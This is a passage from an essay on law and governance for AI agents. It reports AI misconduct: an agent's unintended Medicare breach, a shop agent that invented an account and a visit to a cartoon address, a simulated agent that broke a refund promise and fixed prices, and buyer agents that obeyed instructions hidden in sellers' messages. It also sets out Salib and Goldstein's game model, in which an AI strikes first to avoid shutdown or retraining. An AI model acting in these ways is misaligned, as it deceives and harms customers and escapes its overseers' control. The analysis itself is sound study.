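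It is also unclear whether anyone committed a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news report, states that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. When journalists asked the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had escaped charges for lack of a law, he didn't answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Hacking laws usually require that a person intended to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to.

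In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One is to consider creating an offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model did harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the harm, or that the agent had a guilty mind. A new regulator could fine companies that don't report incidents quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so for now companies still decide whether to report incidents.

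A company that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason to look less hard for incidents. The planned rules would apparently give some protection to companies that report on time. This could work if the penalty for hiding a breach is much larger than the penalty for having one, and if the regulator sometimes finds breaches on its own.

The regulator would be another agent in the chain. Legislators can't write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, so they will have to give the regulator discretion. By Fukuyama's rule, it should have only as much discretion as its skills justify. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people with those skills would come from. If they come from AI companies and hope to return there, the government will have a second principal-agent problem.

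### Holding office without fear

The empty last row of the table suggests that only a being that can suffer a penalty should be allowed to hold public office. People give officials power over others on the condition that they can make officials regret abusing it. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent feels no regret, so on this view it should never be a minister or a judge, however good its decisions are.

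Fear of punishment is only one way to get good conduct from officials. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1999 that voters can use an election either to punish bad politicians or to select good ones. Someone who would behave well anyway doesn't need the threat. Ancient Athens relied heavily on punishment. It chose most of its officials by lot, which does nothing to select the best, and examined their conduct at the end of their term. Those who had done wrong were fined or more severely punished. A government that employed AI agents would have to rely on selection instead, because it couldn't frighten them. It could test many versions of a system, install the best one and replace it if it performed badly.

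Selection works only if a system's behaviour in testing predicts its behaviour in office, which is uncertain for systems that may recognise when they are being tested. Replacing a system may also change little if the new one comes from the same supplier and shares most of its training.

Developers could try to build an AI system that did mind losing its post. It would then meet the condition for holding office, but it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Human officials have the same motives, but an AI system could also act on them by copying itself to another computer. It seems safer to have AI systems that don't care about keeping their position, and to accept that punishment won't work on them.

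In that case a person has to hold the office, even if an AI agent does most of the work. Appointing somebody to take the blame isn't enough. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system she hardly controls, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If the permit agent prepares 400 decisions a day and an official has to approve each one, she has 72 seconds per permit in an eight-hour day without breaks. She could be fined or dismissed for a bad permit, so the office would satisfy the rule about penalties. But she wouldn't have time to read the files, and punishing her wouldn't improve later decisions.

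## Ownership, contracts and legal standing for AI agents

Unlike a public official, a shopkeeper needn't be wise or public-spirited, but she has to own what she sells, keep her promises and pay for the damage if she breaks them. Liberal theorists assumed that only persons can do these things. Locke argued in 1689 that people come to own things by working on them, because they already own their labour. Hume wrote in 1740 that a peaceful society depends on three rules: people keep what they have, it changes hands only by consent, and they do what they have promised. The rules support one another, since someone who owns nothing can't pay for the damage if she breaks a promise.

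An AI agent can already find a seller, negotiate a price and place an order. But it owns nothing and can't pay damages for a broken contract, so courts look for someone who can.

### Who is buying?

When an AI agent orders printer paper, the law treats the order as its user's. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that no person has read, and it binds the people or firms using them. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

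Attributing the deal to a user settles who pays, but whether a contract is valid sometimes also depends on what somebody knew. In 2017, after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, a customer's trading program sold at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades and the customer sued. Singapore's highest court ruled for the customer in 2020. It decided whether the buyers' mistake undid the sales by asking what the customer's programmer had known when he wrote the program, because the program only followed his rules. An AI agent that sets its own prices has no programmer who wrote its pricing rules. If it notices that a seller has left a zero off a price and hurries to buy while its user is asleep, it is unclear whether the law would treat the user as having known about the mistake.

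### Suing a ship

Sometimes a deal can't be attributed to anyone. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then cheats a customer, the customer has no one to sue. They propose borrowing a solution from maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship has a mind. A court could likewise seize an AI agent's funds or shut down its software.

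This approach treats legal personhood as a bundle of capacities that a legislature can grant separately.

| Capacity | What it is useful for |
|---|---|
| Binding a user to a contract | Everyday buying and selling, which the law already allows |
| Being sued | Giving victims a defendant when they can't find an owner |
| Holding money or insurance | Making sure that a successful lawsuit pays out |
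| Making and enforcing contracts in its own name | Giving the agent something to gain from trade |
| Suing people who damage it or its property | Keeping others from taking by force what it earned |
| Voting or holding office | None of these purposes |

Ordinary commerce needs only the first three. For the third, Leibo and colleagues draw on Roman law, under which a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. An AI agent might have to register a similar fund or take out insurance before doing business. A fund alone would protect owners better than victims. If an agent with a $50,000 fund caused $400,000 of damage, the victims would bear the other $350,000. Compulsory insurance could cover more of the damage, and insurers would have a reason to inspect the agents.

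Ships are also much easier to arrest than software. A sanctioned agent could copy itself and open a new account, like a bankrupt trader who starts again under another company name. Leibo and colleagues conclude that institutions would have to make it artificially hard for an agent to change its identity. Registration alone won't achieve this, because a dishonest operator won't register, so banks and cloud companies would also have to refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

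### States that rule it out

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's law also denies it to bodies of water, plants and the weather, so its legislators were probably thinking of the New Zealand river that has legal personhood as much as of software. House Bill 469, as introduced in Ohio in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, forbidding them to marry, own property or manage a company, and making the people behind them responsible for harm. It was still in committee at the end of 2025, and a similar bill in Missouri lapsed that year.

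These laws would stop a company from using Air Canada's excuse, although the airline lost its case without such a law. They don't help the victim of an ownerless agent, who needs someone to sue or a compensation fund. They may also be easier to avoid than they look. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that someone could set up a limited liability company, adopt rules that put software in charge, and then leave. The company would own property and sign contracts, while the software made the decisions. Other lawyers doubt that courts would tolerate a company without members, but a company with one member who never interferes would work almost as well.

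### Reasons to strike first

Leibo and colleagues want legal standing for AI agents mainly so that people can sue the agents. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want AI systems to be able to sue people too, and argue that this would make people safer. Their argument is about future systems that pursue goals people don't share, can anticipate what people will do, and might win a fight with people but wouldn't be certain to.

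They model the relationship as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. The result is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

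"Attack" here includes humans shutting a system down, retraining it or controlling it completely, all of which an owner may legally do today. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. A system that foresees this has little to gain by waiting to attack. Threatening to punish it wouldn't help, because it already expects the worst. The company also has too little reason to be careful, since it gets the benefit of replacing the system while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

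Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. With some payoffs, this produces an uneasy peace in which people exploit the AI and it obeys, because the right raises its payoff from obeying from nothing to 1,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, the right could no longer secure peace. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People also lose something for as long as they respect the right, so the AI would expect them to abandon it.

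### Making peace pay

Trade is different because both sides gain. For example, people might give an AI computing power to use as it likes in return for designing a vaccine. Without enforceable contracts, whoever delivers first risks getting nothing back. If a court can enforce the contract, both can safely go ahead. A contract between people and AIs not to attack each other would be useless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it, but small contracts don't have this problem.

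In the model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. For this to work, the AI also needs property rights, or others could confiscate its earnings. It must also be able to sue people who harm it, or they could extort what they would otherwise have to buy. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the property of the merchants it arrested. Foreign traders lost the credit they had extended to those merchants and became reluctant to deal with Portugal.

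They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally only mean more deals were needed. This is too optimistic. If each deal counts for 1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3/0.01, or 300, so trade never matches the 5,000 an attack is worth. With these payoffs, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per deal. That may be realistic if the two sides trade every minute, but not if they trade once a year. The model also keeps the value of an attack fixed forever, although successful trade would leave more to seize.

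Even when trade is worth more than war, each side has to trust the other, because an AI that expects an attack still does better to strike first. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, trading is the better choice only if the chance of being attacked is below 50 percent. That threshold rises to 83 percent if trade is worth 10,000 and falls to 9 percent if it is worth 5,100.

To build this trust, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still take what the AI produces. Giving up that advantage would show that people intended to honor the rights. But Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that early rights could be reversed, because people would unite to withdraw them if an AI did something terrible. An AI could conclude from this that its property wasn't secure.

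The rights would come with duties. AI systems might have to keep records for regulators, and the law could forbid them to improve themselves without supervision, buy weapons or invest in political influence. Salib and Goldstein would also deny them rights to privacy and to copy themselves freely. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote, since foreign companies and many immigrants trade securely without being able to vote. They also set aside the question of what AI systems might be owed as persons. Even if the main argument fails, fines can deter only those who have something to lose.

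### Can AI agents keep a bargain?

In the model, the AI keeps the same goals and protects its interests over thousands of rounds, but today's AI agents have not done either very reliably.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, searched for suppliers and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Staff easily talked it into discounts. When one of them offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. At one point it claimed to have gone in person to sign a contract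 at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The shop's worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

Newer models with better tools made far fewer losses in a second phase later that year, but they were still gullible. The agents were ready to agree on a price months ahead for a large delivery of onions, until a staff member pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

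A shopkeeper who gives up profit because a customer asks nicely doesn't have stable interests in Salib and Goldstein's sense. Developers train these models to be helpful, so it is hard to say whether the agent, which wasn't earning the profit for itself, was bad at pursuing it or was partly pursuing something else.

A more single-minded agent caused different problems. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine for a year, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance. The agent promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. In a version with competitors, it also organised price-fixing. The broken promise supports Salib and Goldstein's view that promises need enforcement, because the simulation had no court that could make the agent pay. But the agent's goal came from a line in its instructions,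 which could have been changed the next day.

It is also unclear who would keep the bargain. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player and don't settle how to tell one system from another. They think copies with identical goals may act as one. If so, a court could hold every copy to a contract that one signed. If the copies' goals then diverged, some would be bound by promises they wouldn't have made. Retraining raises the same question over time, because the developer could replace the goals that made the contract worth keeping. People aren't one player either, and a single company could end the peace for everyone by deleting a system.

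### What people would have left to sell

Peace through trade lasts only while people have something that AI systems want. If people sold only land and machines, the peace would end when these ran out, so Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human work remaining valuable after AI systems can do all of it better. They think comparative advantage makes this possible. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by hiring an accountant for $300, because she can earn $500 in that half-hour. A very capable AI might hire people to maintain its computers for the same reason, if it could use its own computing time for something far more valuable to it.

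The lawyer is short of time, but an AI system that can copy itself would be short of chips or electricity. If it lacks chips, it can hire people, who don't need chips to live. If it lacks electricity, people compete with it for power, and Salib and Goldstein admit that it would then do better to take over the power supply. They suggest that a stronger AI might solve this by inventing fusion reactors, which may be true, but people would have to survive until it invented them.

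Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Horses could still pull carts more cheaply than some early lorries, but people stopped using most horses for work once their earnings no longer covered the cost of feed and stables.

Peace can also be unfair. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both are better off with any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. But if the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, it can expect 72 percent from war and people only 8. Both would still prefer peace, but people might have to accept 9 percent of everything. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could improve their position by preparing to destroy advanced chip production if they lost. The AI would then expect to gain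 less from war, if it believed the threat.

The evidence that trade brings peace comes from studies of people. Indian towns with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These people could be hurt, were roughly equal in strength and couldn't copy themselves. Europe's great powers could also be hurt, were roughly equal in strength and traded heavily with one another, but they still went to war in 1914.

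### Markets with a fence

AI agents are starting to trade with one another on people's behalf. Microsoft researchers tested this in 2025 with the *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, for example to order a meal. Some models chose well when the search results were good, but agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Some models were also easy to manipulate, and the weakest sent all their payments to a business that hid instructions in its messages. Buyers are supposed to discipline sellers by comparing offers, but a market full of such agents would reward sellers for speed and trickery.

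One response is to keep agents' trade separate from everyone else's. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomasev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how easily money and financial problems can cross their boundaries. They think the world is heading toward a vast agent economy that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human one. An economy deliberately closed off from the human one could contain a crash before it reached people's savings, but it would be less useful, since an agent that can't spend real money can't buy groceries for someone. A partial barrier might limit how much an agent could spend in an hour, or delay large payments until a person had reviewed them.

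Tomasev and colleagues also suggest giving each person's agent the same amount of a special currency, so that agents could bid for scarce resources on equal terms. This would work only while people couldn't buy more of the currency with ordinary money. Even then, some agents would spend it better than others.

### The better bargainer

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, examine what happens when people differ in whether they can use AI agents at all, how good their agents are, and how many they can run. A better agent may reason more accurately, work faster, have access to more databases or negotiate harder. Someone with more agents can try many approaches at once, although adding agents helps less if they all think alike. In their view, running many agents is closer to directing a workforce than to owning a better tool.

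Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how the quality of people's agents affects the deals they get. Each of 69 employees had $100 to spend, and Claude agents bought and sold their belongings for them, making 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, some people had a stronger model and others a weaker one. Those with the stronger model got better deals, but those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice. The participants were a small group of colleagues selling things they could do without, but the result is still worrying because people who don't know they are getting worse deals won't complain or look for a better agent.

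Small advantages in negotiation add up for whoever makes the most deals. Suppose a company lets 100,000 flats, and its agents get $30 more a year from each tenant than they would if the tenants' agents were equally good. The company gains $3 million a year, while no tenant loses enough to make a dispute worthwhile. It can spend some of the money on better agents and some on politics. If the city proposes a limit on rents, the company's agents can study every clause, draft amendments and prepare a separate argument for each councillor. The tenants have together lost the same $3 million, but they would have to find one another and agree on a plan before they could pay for a response.

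Sharp and colleagues point out that agents could also narrow the gap. Agents could help tenants find one another, compare leases and draft their own proposal, which used to take money or a lot of spare time. Cheap agents could also spot deceptive prices and claim benefits that people didn't know about. How much this helps depends on the task. To compare washing machine prices or fill in a form, an agent only has to be good enough, so falling costs help almost everyone. In a negotiation, it has to match the agent on the other side, and a richer opponent can always buy the newer model or run more copies.

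A government could give everyone a capable agent free of charge, as some provide lawyers to people who can't afford them. People who can't pay for an agent would benefit most, but they would also depend on it most and suffer most when it failed. A free agent would work better against a landlord than against the government that provided it. If the family next door to the warehouse used the city's free agent to challenge the permit, they would be relying on software that their opponent had chosen.
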